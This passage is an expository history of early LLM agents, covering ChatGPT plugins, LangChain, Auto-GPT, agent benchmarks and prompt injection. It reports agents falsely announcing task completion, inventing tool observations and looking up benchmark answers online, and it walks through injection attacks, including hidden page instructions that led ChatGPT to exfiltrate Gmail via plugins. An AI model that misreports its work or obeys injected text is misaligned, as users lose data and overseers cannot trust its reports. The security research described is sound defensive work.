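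These controls depended on the user's choices. By default, a second language model at Zapier read ChatGPT's instruction and guessed any details the user had not set. A user who enabled sending email without specifying the recipient gave both models a good deal of freedom. So Davidad was right that the sandbox did not isolate ChatGPT from the world. But it did prevent code the model wrote from contacting arbitrary computers on the internet without anyone approving that kind of action.

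### Klarna's plugin in LangChain

On March 27, four days after the launch, Harrison Chase, posting as hwchase17 (2023), published a short program that loaded the manifest of Klarna's shopping plugin into LangChain. The program used a model from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. This was possible because the manifest and the specification were ordinary files on Klarna's website and did not depend on ChatGPT.

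LangChain's *ChatGPT Plugins* contains a complete run with an OpenAI model. The agent was the zero-shot ReAct agent described above, and the question was which T-shirts Klarna had. In shortened and slightly reworded form, the run was:

```
Thought:      I should check whether the Klarna API lists T-shirts.
Action:       KlarnaProducts
Action Input: None
Observation:  [usage guide and OpenAPI specification]
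Thought:      I can use this API to search for them.
Action:       requests_get
Action Input: [Klarna's address]/products?q=t%20shirts
Observation:  {"products": [{"name": "Lacoste Men's Pack of
              Plain T-Shirts", "price": "$26.60", ...}, ...]}
Thought:      I have the list of T-shirts.
Final Answer: [the names of five products]
```

The first action called `KlarnaProducts`, a tool that returned the plugin's documentation without contacting the shop's search service. The executor added the documentation to the prompt as an observation, and the model learned from it the search service's address and the names of its parameters. The second action used a general tool for web requests, and the model wrote the full address, including the code `%20` for the space in "t shirts".

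ChatGPT put the documentation into the prompt when the user enabled the plugin, so it could have searched in its first call to the model and answered in its second. LangChain's agent needed three calls, but a plugin it never used would have taken up little space in the prompt. LangChain also gave the model the complete specification, including the reply format, which ChatGPT's conversion left out.

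The answer had two faults. The model listed only the products' names, without links or prices, although Klarna's usage guide said that the results would include links and that the user should see them. It also presented the five products as the T-shirts available at Klarna, when they were only the first results of a search. The model could have requested more results with a parameter in the specification, but did not. As in the Olivia Wilde example, the loop worked as designed, but nothing checked the answer against the observations.

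LangChain could load only plugins that required no login. This excluded any plugin that acted on a user's behalf, because OpenAI required a login for those. The Klarna run therefore shows that a framework could reproduce plugin lookups, but it doesn't show whether one could reproduce actions such as booking tables or sending messages. LangChain's web request tool also accepted any address the model wrote, while ChatGPT restricted each plugin to its own domain.

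### Plugins and agent loops compared

The table compares ChatGPT's third-party plugins with a typical LangChain agent of spring 2023.

| | LangChain agent | ChatGPT plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the loop | the developer's program | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the tools | the developer | the user, up to three per conversation |
| Who hosts the tools | the developer or an outside service | the company that made the plugin |
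| How the model learns about tools | a name and a short description in the prompt | a manifest and an OpenAPI specification, converted into TypeScript-like text |
| Format of a tool call | labelled lines of text, which a regular expression finds | an endpoint and JSON-like parameters |
| Login | usually the developer's own key | none, a key, or the user's account with the service |
| Confirmation by the user | only if the developer adds it | required for requests that might change data |
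| Number of steps | 15 by default | controlled by OpenAI, with several calls possible |
| Choice of model | any model the developer can connect | OpenAI's models only |

The model's role is much the same in both columns, and most of the differences are in who controls the other parts. A LangChain developer could change the prompt, the model or the step limit, and had to handle parsing errors. A plugin developer had no access to the loop and could influence it only through the plugin's descriptions and replies. Rickard noted an advantage of this separation: a plugin isn't tied to a particular model, so it should work with later versions.

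The largest practical improvement of plugins over agent scripts was in how they handled logins. A typical agent script accessed services with the developer's secret keys, which was adequate for a search engine but not for thousands of people's email accounts. Plugins could use OAuth, a standard procedure in which users log in on the service's own site and give ChatGPT limited access without revealing their passwords.

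### Which came first?

OpenAI's announcement lends some support to the idea that the agent frameworks anticipated plugins. OpenAI wrote that many developers were "experimenting with similar ideas" and linked each of those four words to an example. The links, preserved in Tsai's copy, lead to LangChain, *Toolformer*, the survey by Mialon and colleagues, and ACT-1, a model that the startup Adept had trained to operate ordinary software.

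Research on agent loops influenced at least one of the first twelve plugins, Zapier's. Knoop recalls that the ReAct paper particularly excited him, and that Zapier had started trying to connect its actions to language models before OpenAI got in touch. One obstacle was that the description of Gmail's API took up 10,000 tokens, more than any readily available model could read in November 2022. Zapier therefore built an API that needed only an instruction in plain English and returned at most 350 tokens. The company already had a proof of concept when OpenAI proposed a plugin.

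But OpenAI also had its own predecessor, WebGPT, which dates from December 2021, ten months before ReAct and LangChain. The plugins announcement lists WebGPT first among the past work that motivated the browser, followed by systems from other companies, including LaMDA. Jacob Hilton, the second author of the WebGPT paper, also contributed to the announcement. WebGPT had commands to search, click, go back, scroll and quote a passage. If the prompts collected in October 2023 are genuine, ChatGPT's browser could do all five as well.

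Frameworks such as LangChain were public before plugins, and they had shown that a model could choose among unfamiliar tools by reading short descriptions, which WebGPT, with its fixed set of commands, had not. There is no evidence that OpenAI took the design from LangChain, and the wording of its announcement suggests that the two were developed in parallel. The frameworks had no equivalent of the plugin manifest, which any company could publish on its own site for any model to read. OpenAI called its format an early attempt at a standard and expected open standards to emerge, as the Model Context Protocol did the following year.

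### Was the model trained to use plugins?

A few days after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that users could do everything OpenAI was doing by putting calls to GPT-4 into a Python program. A commenter objected strongly, saying that OpenAI had changed the model's weights so that it could use plugins. The commenter argued that a model given only a description of a tool in its prompt will repeat the same mistakes because it cannot learn from them.

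When someone in the thread asked whether OpenAI had said this, the commenter admitted to inferring it. The commenter reasoned that plugins would not work otherwise, because the descriptions of all the plugins would take up too much of the context window. But another participant pointed out that a plugin takes up no space until the user enables it. LangChain's Klarna run also shows that a model could use a plugin's documentation without any training on that plugin.

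Better evidence suggested that OpenAI had trained the model in some way to use plugins. Someone in the discussion quoted a description of the ChatGPT option as "an experimental model that knows when and how to use plugins". Wolfram, whose company had worked with OpenAI on the integration, wrote that the last part of ChatGPT's training taught it when to use outside help, and in particular when to call the Wolfram plugin. Rickard, who had no inside information, thought OpenAI probably had not fine-tuned the model on specific tools, because skipping that step would let it add new plugins without extra work.

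These views conflict less than they seem, because a model can learn to use plugins in general without having seen a particular one. Willison's plugin worked within a day of the launch, too soon for OpenAI to have trained a model on it, so training on each plugin was unnecessary. OpenAI probably did train the model to use plugins in general, given the wording of the description and Wolfram's account. Wolfram's claim about his own plugin is harder to assess, but any specific training had limited effect, since ChatGPT overlooked the plugin in the DNA example and needed a detailed prompt to use it properly.

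### Did plugins add risk?

Mowshowitz's original point was also about safety. If developers could already connect GPT-4 to anything through OpenAI's API, plugins might not have made it more dangerous. Someone replying to davidad made the same point. The argument is fairly strong when applied to experienced programmers. Knoop said any developer could use the API behind Zapier's plugin to build the same thing into another chatbot.

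The commenter answered that training made the model better at using tools than any outside developer could with a prompt. Mowshowitz thanked the commenter and revised the post. A better-trained model is more useful to someone with bad intentions, but it also makes fewer mistakes, so the better training alone does not show that plugins increased overall risk.

Plugins reached people who would never have written an agent loop, which is a stronger reason to expect more risk. A LangChain developer chose all the tools in a program and could test them together, whereas a ChatGPT user could combine three plugins that their makers had never tested together. The attack in May 2023 relied on such a combination. One plugin fetched a web page with hidden instructions, Zapier's plugin read the user's email, and the first plugin sent the result away.

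Some plugins were nevertheless safer than what they replaced. For example, it was safer to analyze a spreadsheet by running a model's Python code in OpenAI's sandbox than by running it on a home computer. The additional risk came mainly from plugins that could read private data or act on a user's behalf, and it grew with the number of people who used them. That number may have been smaller than OpenAI had hoped. In June 2023, Willison quoted a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not think plugins had found a market yet.

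## Auto-GPT and the tests that showed where agent loops failed

In spring 2023, two open-source programs, Auto-GPT by Toran Bruce Richards and BabyAGI by Yohei Nakajima, let users set a goal and leave the steps to the model. By contrast, a LangChain agent of early 2023 stopped after answering one question, and ChatGPT called plugins only in reply to a message. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI became famous within weeks but disappointed many people who tried them. Researchers soon began to measure how often such agents succeeded and to classify their failures.

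### A goal instead of a question

BabyAGI is a short script that works through a list of tasks. One call to the model carries out the first task, another generates new tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the list. The script stores each result as an embedding and retrieves the most relevant ones for the next task. The original version had no tools apart from this memory. It also had no way to detect that it had reached the goal, so it ran until the user stopped it.

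Auto-GPT could also search the web, handle files and run code. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) write that agents of this type differ from others in that they receive only high-level goals at the start, learn about their tools from short instructions and a few examples, and can store and retrieve long-term memories. They also write down a thought, their reasoning, a plan and a criticism of that plan before each action.

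One of their tests used WebShop, the simulated store from the ReAct experiments. The goal was to buy a pink two-pack of hair towels for less than $20. After a search, GPT-4 replied with JSON along these lines:

```
{ "thoughts": {
    "text": "I found a matching item under $20.",
    "reasoning": "The first item fits and costs $4.99.",
    "plan": "- click on it  - check the details  - buy it",
    "criticism": "Going back to the search is unnecessary." },
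  "command": {
    "name": "click",
    "args": { "tool_input": "B08G14B779" } } }
```

Auto-GPT then followed the usual agent loop. Only the `command` field had an effect outside the model. The other fields held what ReAct called thoughts, divided under separate labels. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, but users could approve several in advance or turn off the approval step.

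### Hopes and first results

Users gave Auto-GPT goals as broad as starting a business or making money. Some writers on AI safety thought such programs might turn existing models into general intelligence. One commenter estimated a more than 50% chance that GPT-4, with the right program around it, would be enough for roughly human-level ability.

Many users reported that Auto-GPT repeated the same few steps and ran up a bill without finishing its task. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper on another agent framework, reports that it was hard to get Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks.

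Yang and colleagues ran Auto-GPT with four models on the first 50 WebShop instructions and on 134 games of ALFWorld, the household simulation. The last row of the table gives results for conventional systems trained on human or expert demonstrations of each task.

| Model | WebShop success (%) | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| Claude | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
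| Vicuna | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on demonstrations | 22.7 | 30.6 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had potential for practical use because it beat the trained systems when it ran on GPT-4. Its lead in WebShop was less than one purchase in 50, so it could easily be chance. Its lead in ALFWorld was substantial, but it still lost more than half of the games with GPT-4 and nearly all of them with the weaker models.

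### How the loops broke

In *AgentBench*, published in August 2023, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and ALFWorld. They prompted the models for a thought and an action in each turn, as in ReAct, and recorded how each run ended as well as the score. GPT-4 had the best score in six of the eight environments, with success rates from 32% on the database tasks to 78% in ALFWorld.

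The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way in five of the environments, next to the average score of all the models. "Ended normally" means only that the run finished without one of the listed faults.

| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit or repetition | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux terminal | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 10.8 |
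| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 13.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| ALFWorld | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 13.0 |

More than half of the database runs failed because the software could not parse the model's output. The checks were strict and allowed no second attempt. The required format also resembled formats in the models' training data, so the models produced the familiar formats instead. Vicuna, an open model, scored zero in Auto-GPT because it could not produce the required JSON. Structured tool calls, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023, addressed this problem.

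A tool call can have the right format and still name the wrong tool or give it the wrong input. In ALFWorld, nearly two thirds of the runs ended because the model wrote a command the game didn't offer at that point. Language models write commands that are plausible as text, but many plausible commands don't exist in a given game. A tool's programmers can catch these errors, but they can't catch a valid command that doesn't serve the goal. Claude and GPT-3.5 often failed at instructions that didn't explain how to do the task, such as heating a mug.

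Even with the stop sequence, the model could still invent observations by claiming in its next thought something that no tool had returned. In one WebShop run, the customer wanted a folding storage box measuring 60 × 40 × 40 cm. GPT-4 picked a stool whose title broke off at "Size: 40x40x", wrote that it matched the required size, and entered "N/A" in the criticism field. The store may have offered the stool in other sizes, but the search results did not show this.

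Repetition leads to more repetition, because a prompt that contains the same command many times makes that command the most likely continuation. At the low randomness settings common in these tests, the software then picks it almost every time. Yang and colleagues illustrated the effect by adding suggestions from the trained ALFWorld system to Auto-GPT's prompt. That system tended to get stuck itself, and in one game it repeatedly proposed going to the same cabinet. GPT-3.5 got stuck on the repeated advice, and its wins fell from ten games to four. GPT-4 rejected 85% of the suggestions, and its wins rose from 65 games to 69.

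Agents also lost track of their goals as the context window filled up. Suppose an agent with a 4,000-token window has to compare the prices of five pairs of headphones. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each product page takes 1,000, the window has room for three pages. When the agent opens the fourth, the software has to drop the first, and its price is lost unless the agent has saved it and retrieves it at the right moment.

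Auto-GPT repeated the original goal in the prompt at every step, so it was more likely to lose the record of its progress than the goal. It could then repeat a failed search because the first attempt was no longer in the prompt. Liu and colleagues handled long runs similarly. They kept the task but dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 3,500 tokens, and added a note to the prompt giving the number of missing messages.

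The table shows false reports of success as the gap between runs that ended normally and runs that succeeded. In the Linux terminal, 75.0% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%. In ALFWorld the two figures are almost identical, presumably because the game ends by itself when the task is complete. The gap appears where the model decides when it has finished, because announcing that the task is complete ends the run whether or not the announcement is true.

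Auto-GPT with Claude showed the same fault in Yang and colleagues' version of ALFWorld. It apparently judged that it had completed about 106 of the 134 games, but it had succeeded in only 11 of those. GPT-4 did much better, though it is unclear by how much. Its 65 wins in about 78 completed games would be 83%, but the paper gives 63%.

The prompts and the software around the model strongly affected all these results. GPT-4 won 23% of its ALFWorld games with the ReAct prompts that Verma and colleagues used, 49% in Auto-GPT and 78% in *AgentBench*. The samples were small and the versions of GPT-4 may have differed, but a gap this wide makes it hard to tell how good the model itself was.

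### The tampered calculator

vgel.me's *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them* describes an experiment on what a model does with an observation it doesn't expect. The blogger had seen a run that John Wiseman had posted on Twitter, in which a LangChain agent with a Python console was asked for the tenth Fibonacci number. (Each number in this series is the sum of the previous two.) GPT-3 called a function that did not exist, received an error, wrote the function and called it again. It then gave the correct answer, 55. When it went on to the hundredth number, the program took too long, so GPT-3 replaced it with a faster one and again answered correctly.

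But GPT-3 had never received a result from Python, because its functions returned the number without printing it and LangChain's console passed on only printed text. The observation was empty, and GPT-3 filled in the answer from memory.

To find out when this happens, the blogger gave GPT-3 LangChain's standard prompt with a calculator and asked for the floor area of a room 1,065 meters wide and 88,675 meters long. With the real calculator, GPT-3 correctly answered 94,438,875 square meters. Without a calculator, it answered 945,937,500. The blogger then let GPT-3 write the tool call but typed in false results.

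| Observation | GPT-3's final answer |
|---|---|
| 94,438,875 (correct) | 94,438,875 |
| 94,438,874 | 94,438,874 |
| 2,882 | 2,882 |
| 1,441 | 9,541,875 |
| 1 | 9,521,875 |

GPT-3 accepted the correct product divided by 2, by 4 and by further powers of two down to 2,882, about one 32,768th of the true value. It rejected the next number in the series, 1,441, and made up an answer that was wrong by a factor of ten. There was no clear boundary between the numbers it accepted and those it rejected. It accepted 2,001, 2,002 and 2,003 but rejected 1,999, 2,000, 2,004 and 2,005.

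GPT-3 reasonably rejected an area of one square meter, but it then presented an invented number as the result. A careful person would have repeated the calculation or reported that the calculator was broken. GPT-3 also accepted 2,882 square meters for a room more than 88,000 meters long.

The pattern was different for the Fibonacci question. GPT-3 accepted false results between 1 and 144, but it gave the correct answer, 55, when the observation was 0, "NaN" (code for "not a number") or the nonsense word "figwit". The blogger also looked at the probabilities in a run where the false result was 17. Just before the observation, GPT-3 gave "55" a probability of 99.65%. After reading the observation, it repeated 17 in its answer with a probability of 99.98%.

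A tool can produce the same conflict without tampering. The blogger wrote a function called Numby that returns its input unchanged, except that 5 becomes "5numby". After four ordinary results, GPT-3 received "5numby" and answered 5. Another tool, Zumby, was described as always returning 0. When it returned "zumby" instead, GPT-3 answered 0. When it returned an error message, GPT-3 tried once more with a different input, was told that the tool was no longer available, and again answered 0.

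These examples are mostly single runs with one model, so they don't show how often GPT-3 ignored its tools. In them, GPT-3 treated an observation as one more piece of evidence, which it could weigh against its memory, the tool's description and earlier results. This can protect an agent from a broken or malicious tool, but GPT-3 did it inconsistently in these examples, and the user would have had to read the full transcript to notice.

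### When a right answer proves little

Wiseman's run looked like a success because the answer was right. How much a right answer reveals depends on how likely the model was to give it without the tool. Let *u* be the share of runs in which the model relies on the tool's result, *a* its accuracy in those runs, and *m* its accuracy when it answers from memory. Among the runs with a right answer, the share that relied on the tool is

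```
u × a / ( u × a + (1 − u) × m )
```

Suppose the model relies on the tool half the time and is always right when it does. If it has memorized the tenth Fibonacci number, *m* is 1, and a right answer leaves the probability that it relied on the tool at 50%. If it can guess the product of two long numbers only once in a hundred attempts, *m* is 0.01, and a right answer raises that probability to 99%.

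A more direct test is to change the observation and see whether the answer changes too, as the blogger did. Reading the transcript also helps, although in Wiseman's case the only sign of a problem was an empty line. A benchmark that scores only final answers therefore has to use questions that a model is unlikely to answer from memory.

### Ten steps in a row

Even a fairly reliable agent can do badly on long tasks. If an agent completes each of a task's *n* necessary steps with probability *p* and cannot correct mistakes, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete about 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. At 99% per step, it would complete about 90% and 61%.

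This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. Real agents violate the assumption in several ways. They can notice mistakes and try again, for example. If the agent notices a failed step with probability *r* and gets one more attempt, the step succeeds with probability

```
p + (1 − p) × r × p
```

For *p* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.8 this is 98.8%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 60% to 89%.

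Failures can also share a cause. An agent might misread a tool's documentation in 5% of its ten-step tasks, get every step of those tasks wrong, and make no other mistakes. Each step would still succeed 95% of the time on average, but so would the whole task. A second attempt would not help, because the agent would misread the documentation again.

Evidence on recovery comes from *ToolBench*, a collection of 16,464 real web APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI, with instructions written by ChatGPT. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *ToolLLM* that a mistaken action in a ReAct run could lead to further errors and trap the model in a loop, such as repeatedly calling an API the wrong way. They therefore let the model return to an earlier point in the run and try a different call. The table gives ChatGPT's pass rate in percent, as judged by a ChatGPT-based program that agreed with human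 graders 87% of the time.

| Method | One tool | Several tools from one collection | Average of all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ReAct, repeated at the same cost as backing up | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| Backing up to an earlier point | 58.0 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Backing up to an earlier step nearly doubled the average pass rate and helped most when a task needed several tools. Starting over helped much less. If the attempts had been independent, two would have raised the pass rate from 35.3% to 58%, but repeated attempts reached only 44.5%. ReAct evidently failed on some instructions every time, as expected if failures share causes.

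Returning to an earlier point in the transcript works well for looking things up, but it is less useful for an agent that sends messages or places orders, because it doesn't undo those actions.

### GAIA: plugins, Auto-GPT and people

*GAIA*, from November 2023, is the most informative of the early benchmarks for this history, because it tested GPT-4 with ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT on the same questions as people. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, collected 466 questions that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. (Mialon was also the first author of the survey of augmented language models mentioned earlier, and one co-author worked at AutoGPT.)

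An easy question asks how many patients took part in a particular acne trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A hard one is about a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the astronaut who looks smaller, find the other members of that astronaut's training group, and work out which member spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

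Level 1 questions generally require at most one tool and five steps, and Level 2 questions require several tools and between five and ten steps. Level 3 has no upper limit. Each question has one short answer that a program can check, and the question writers had to make sure the answer did not appear online in plain text. Two other people independently answered each question to check that it was unambiguous. Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 questions secret.

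| | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Minutes per question, Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 6.8 and 10.5 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.65 and 0.53 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.19 and 0.15 |
| Search engine, first page of results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 (Level 1) |

Overall, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins about 15%. Tools did help GPT-4. When asked which city a set of Vietnamese moth specimens had ended up in, it replied that it could not browse the internet. With browsing, it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in a single search. In some runs it also refined a query or went back after a poor result.

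Auto-GPT answered only one of the 245 Level 2 questions correctly, fewer than GPT-4 did without tools. It was also slower, taking more than eleven minutes per question. Mialon and colleagues suspected that these results were partly due to how Auto-GPT called GPT-4, including its prompt and settings.

The comparison favors plugins, however. ChatGPT could not choose among all the plugins in the store, so the researchers chose the code interpreter or up to three plugins, depending on what they thought each question required. Auto-GPT had to choose its own tools. Plugins also changed or disappeared from the store during the tests, so nobody could repeat the measurement exactly. Mialon and colleagues call the score an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable plugins and automatic selection.

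### The benchmarks in 2026

Agents now do about as well on *GAIA* as people. The table shows some of the best results over time.

| Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 14.6 |
| April 2024 | MMAC-Copilot | 25.9 |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose agent | 64.8 |
| February 2026 | Lemon Agent | 91.4 |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | 93.4 |

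The figures for 2024 and February 2026 come from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) and *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026), and the latest figure comes from GAIA's official leaderboard. The leaderboard's top entry combines several models and scored 87.8% on Level 3, where every system scored zero in 2023. The October 2025 result comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran many models under the same conditions on the 165 questions with public answers.

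Publicly available answers have become a problem for benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) re-examined one company's runs, withdrew an earlier score of 77.6%, and found seven runs, all with correct answers, that had accessed known sources of *GAIA* data. The leaderboard no longer accepts results on the public questions because they are "no longer informative".

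A high score on the familiar questions also doesn't fully carry over to new ones. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), an agent that scored 76.4% on the public questions scored 59.5% on an extended set of 378 tasks. *Gaia2* (2026), the successor to *GAIA*, adds ambiguous requests, time limits and an unreliable environment, and runs every model in the same basic ReAct loop. The best model in its first results, GPT-5 (2025), completed 42.1% of the tasks, all of which an average person could solve.

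Agents have become much better at recovering from faults. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on *GAIA* rates 15 agents on reliability as well as accuracy. Of these, 14 score at least 0.95 out of 1 for robustness to faults, though their scores for robustness to changes in the prompt range from 0.66 to 1. In the company runs in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, the agent revised its plan in about 38% of tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

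*ToolBench* has aged worse because it depends on thousands of services that its creators don't control. *StableToolBench* (2024) found that only 44.4% of the APIs still worked. It also repeated a test of ToolLLaMA, the model that Qin and colleagues had trained on *ToolBench* data, and measured a pass rate of 34.0% instead of the published 57.0%. Pass rates from different years are therefore not comparable. *ToolBench* is still in use, and *ToolGate* (2026) describes it as widely adopted.

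*AgentBench* is still a standard reference for tests in interactive environments. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) lists it with WebShop and other agent benchmarks, but criticizes many of them for mainly measuring whether an agent can complete a task. An overall score can hide why an agent failed, which *AgentBench*'s table of outcomes was meant to show.

### Tools without a manual

Most of these tests give the model a reasonably accurate description of each tool. In practice, agents often encounter tools more like Zumby, whose description is false. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues) tests whether a model can learn how such tools behave by using them.

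The paper gives two reasons why a tool may be hard to understand. Its documentation may be missing or wrong, or its behavior may be too complicated to describe fully, as with a search engine. In one example, two tools both answer questions in plain English, but when asked how long a person with flu is contagious, one relies on sources such as Reddit and the other on a medical journal. This difference is clear from a few of their answers but not from their descriptions.

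*OpaqueToolsBench* has three parts. The first consists of simple function calls, with the functions' names disguised and their descriptions removed. In the second, the model plays chess by choosing at each turn which of several unlabelled chess programs should suggest the move. Some programs are stronger overall, while others are good only at a certain stage of the game. In the third, the model has to find obscure facts with several search tools. Each tool covers a different part of a document collection, and the model is not told which part.

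Existing methods for improving tool descriptions did badly. One shortens long documentation, which doesn't help when a tool has none. Another tries out each tool separately before the task begins, which takes a lot of resources and doesn't show how the tools work together. Hallinan and colleagues propose ToolObserver, in which an agent attempts whole tasks, a second model reads the transcripts and rewrites the descriptions, and the agent tries again with the new descriptions. ToolObserver beat the existing methods by 18.6% on average. When it had to learn about new tools during the task, it used 3.5 to 7.5 times fewer tokens than the best existing method.

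## Prompt injection and unsafe plugins

In an agent loop, the result of one tool call influences the next, so whoever wrote that result has some influence over what the agent does. This hardly matters with a calculator, but web pages and emails contain text by strangers, some of whom may want the agent to do things its user never asked for.

### Instructions and data in one text

Suppose that a user asks an agent to summarize a web page. When the harness calls the model for the second time, the prompt has these parts:

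```
Part of the prompt                       Who wrote it
Instructions and tool descriptions       the developer
"Summarize this page"                    the user
Tool call: read_page                     the model
Observation: [text of the page]          anyone who can edit the page
```

The model receives the left column as one sequence of tokens. The label "Observation:" shows where the page begins, but nothing stops the model from following a sentence on the page as if the user had written it. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the application that overrides the developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal its hidden prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text where the application will read it later, and the victim is usually the user.

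Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, which can happen when a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the input contains SQL commands of its own. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, but this creates only a tendency, which a cleverly worded page may overcome.

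### The first systematic tests

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. The paper first appeared in February 2023, a month before ChatGPT plugins, and a later version added tests with GPT-4. The group built a chat application with mock tools for searching the web, opening URLs, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. One version used an older GPT-3 model with LangChain and a ReAct prompt, while the GPT-4 version needed only a description of the tools. The tools returned prepared content, so no attack reached a real system.

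In one test, an email contained instructions that made the assistant read the user's address book and forward the email to the people in it. Such an email could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another test, the model saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the notes and followed the injected instructions again.

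Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the page the user had open. They put their instructions in the page's code comments, which the browser does not display. In one session, Bing Chat told the user about a free gift card and added that the offer was for a limited time, although the instructions had not specified how to persuade anyone. Bing Chat normally ended the session when a user typed a prompt meant to get around its restrictions, but it followed such prompts when they came from a page, apparently because its filter checked only what the user typed.

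Attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were less reliable. A comment in an imported package could influence the suggestions, but it had much less effect in larger programs.

The paper reports that the attack prompts often worked on the first attempt, but it gives no success rates. Its evidence is individual sessions, which show only that the attacks were possible. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT plugins.

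### From a web page to a mailbox

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights with Expedia's plugin. In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, a journalist reproduced the effect by adding an instruction to the end of a copy of an article. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly, then started planning a trip from Seattle to Hawaii and called the flight plugin without asking.

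An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* gives the steps of the email theft mentioned earlier:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
2. The page contains instructions, which enter the conversation as part of WebPilot's reply.
3. ChatGPT uses Zapier's plugin, which the user has connected to Gmail, to fetch the latest email, and summarizes it.
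4. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
5. ChatGPT has WebPilot open that address, and the server receives the summary as part of the request.

On May 19, 2023, Willison (2023) called this the first working example he had seen of an injection attack that stole private data through plugins.

Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot fetched the pages ChatGPT requested, and Zapier read email with the user's permission. Security researchers call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy, because an attacker tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. Similarly, a malicious web page can make a browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. That attack can usually only trigger an action, whereas an attacker could also make ChatGPT read private data and pass it on.

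### What OpenAI changed

Zapier made the first fix by adding a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because injected text could have made ChatGPT open it.

On June 13, 2023, OpenAI acknowledged in *Function calling and other API updates* that untrusted data from a tool could instruct the model to do unintended things, as a demonstration had shown. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. OpenAI also added a rule to the plugin store's published criteria that it would reject plugins that acted without confirmation.

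Rehberger saw little sign that OpenAI enforced this rule. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, the store then had 445 plugins. Of these, 51 used OAuth, so they could probably act on a user's behalf. Rehberger tried a few of them and found more with the same weakness. One was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub. A malicious page could use it to make all of a user's private code public. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times and received little or no response.

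OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted a GitHub issue, apparently by accident, and the report reached the front page of Hacker News. Other plugins remained vulnerable, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

Attackers could also get data out without a plugin. ChatGPT displayed images from any web address, and loading an image sends the full address, including any text in it, to the image's server. Rehberger reported this in April 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that in December, ChatGPT's web version began to check addresses before loading images. Rehberger tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine still loaded, so an attacker could still leak some text one character at a time. The iPhone app did not yet have the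 check.

After OpenAI retired plugins in 2024, developers could use "actions" to connect custom versions of ChatGPT to web services. If a developer marked an action as consequential, ChatGPT asked the user before carrying it out. This safeguard did not protect ChatGPT's built-in tools. Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* showed that web pages could add or delete entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the attacks worked almost every time. Greshake and colleagues had shown the same danger with the notes in their mock application.

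### Two studies of the plugin store

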